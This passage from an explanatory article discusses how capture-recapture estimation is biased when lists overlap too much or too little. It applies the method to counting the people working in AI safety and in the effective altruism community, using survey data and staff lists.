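A worse problem arises when people on one list are especially likely to be on the other. Suppose the field has 2,000 people, and 500 of them have many contacts in it. Those 500 are much more likely than the others to go to the conference and to work at an organization the compiler knows.

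| | People | On the first list | On the second list | Expected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well connected | 500 | 300 | 200 | 120 |
| Others | 1,500 | 100 | 100 | 6.7 |
| Total | 2,000 | 400 | 300 | 126.7 |

The lists are as long as before, but the estimate is now 400 × 300/126.7, or about 950, less than half the true number. Applying the formula to each group separately would give the correct 500 and 1,500, but the compiler would need to know who is well connected. The overlap in the larger group would also be only about seven people, so one person more or fewer would change that group's estimate by about 200.

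Lists can also overlap too little. Grant recipients and company employees are mostly different people, so an estimate based on those two lists would be too high. The method also can't detect people who have no chance of being on either list. If 1,000 more researchers published only in Chinese and belonged to no listed organization, the estimate would not change.

With a third list, analysts can estimate how strongly each pair of lists is connected, but they still have to assume that no further connection links all three. That assumption would be doubtful in AI safety if the lists came from a forum, a conference and a fellowship that advertise to the same people.

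### Attempts to use the method

Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate for AI safety. The closest attempt concerns the EA community. Using the 2019 EA Survey, its organizers compared the number of respondents who belonged to various groups with the size of those groups:

- 613 respondents said they were members of the EA Forum, which had 1,522 active accounts (40%).
- 907 said they belonged to a local group, and organizers estimated that such groups had 2,124 regular attendees (43%).
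- 11 of 28 people who answered a poll in a chat workspace shared by EA organizations had taken the survey (39%).

The team concluded that the survey had reached about 40% of highly engaged people. Its 926 highly engaged respondents therefore implied a total of 2,315. The capture–recapture formula, with the forum as the second list, gives almost the same total: 926 × 1,522/613, or about 2,300.

The agreement between the three checks is less reassuring because they share a bias. People who use the forum, attend a group or work at an EA organization are more likely than others to hear about the survey. If the survey reached only 25% of the highly engaged people outside these groups, the true total would be higher. The team estimated that the whole community had about 6,500 people, with a 90% interval of 4,700 to 10,000, after allowing for lower response rates among less engaged people.

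A different second list doubled that figure. A reader noted that 843 respondents to the 2018 survey were members of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income. The organization had 4,400 members, so the survey reached 19% of them, which implied a community of about 13,000. The survey team objected that many people who take the pledge are not involved in the EA community. A list of conference authors would pose the same problem for AI safety, since many of them have no connection to the field's organizations.

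McAleese's check of Google Scholar profiles also allows a rough estimate of the total number of non-technical staff. In 2022, about 37 of the 45 people with the label "AI governance" worked at an organization on his list. Scaling the list's roughly 100 non-technical FTEs by 45/37 gives about 122. This treats FTEs as people and can't account for policy staff who have no Scholar profile and work at unlisted organizations.

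For technical researchers, someone could estimate how many people are missing from both sources by matching the safety authors Roytburg and Miller identified with the names on staff pages. Researchers at well-known organizations are probably more likely to publish at major conferences, so the estimate would tend to be too low and could serve as a minimum. Both lists would have to cover the same year, because an author who left the field in 2021 wouldn't be on a 2026 staff page, and each such author would push the estimate up.
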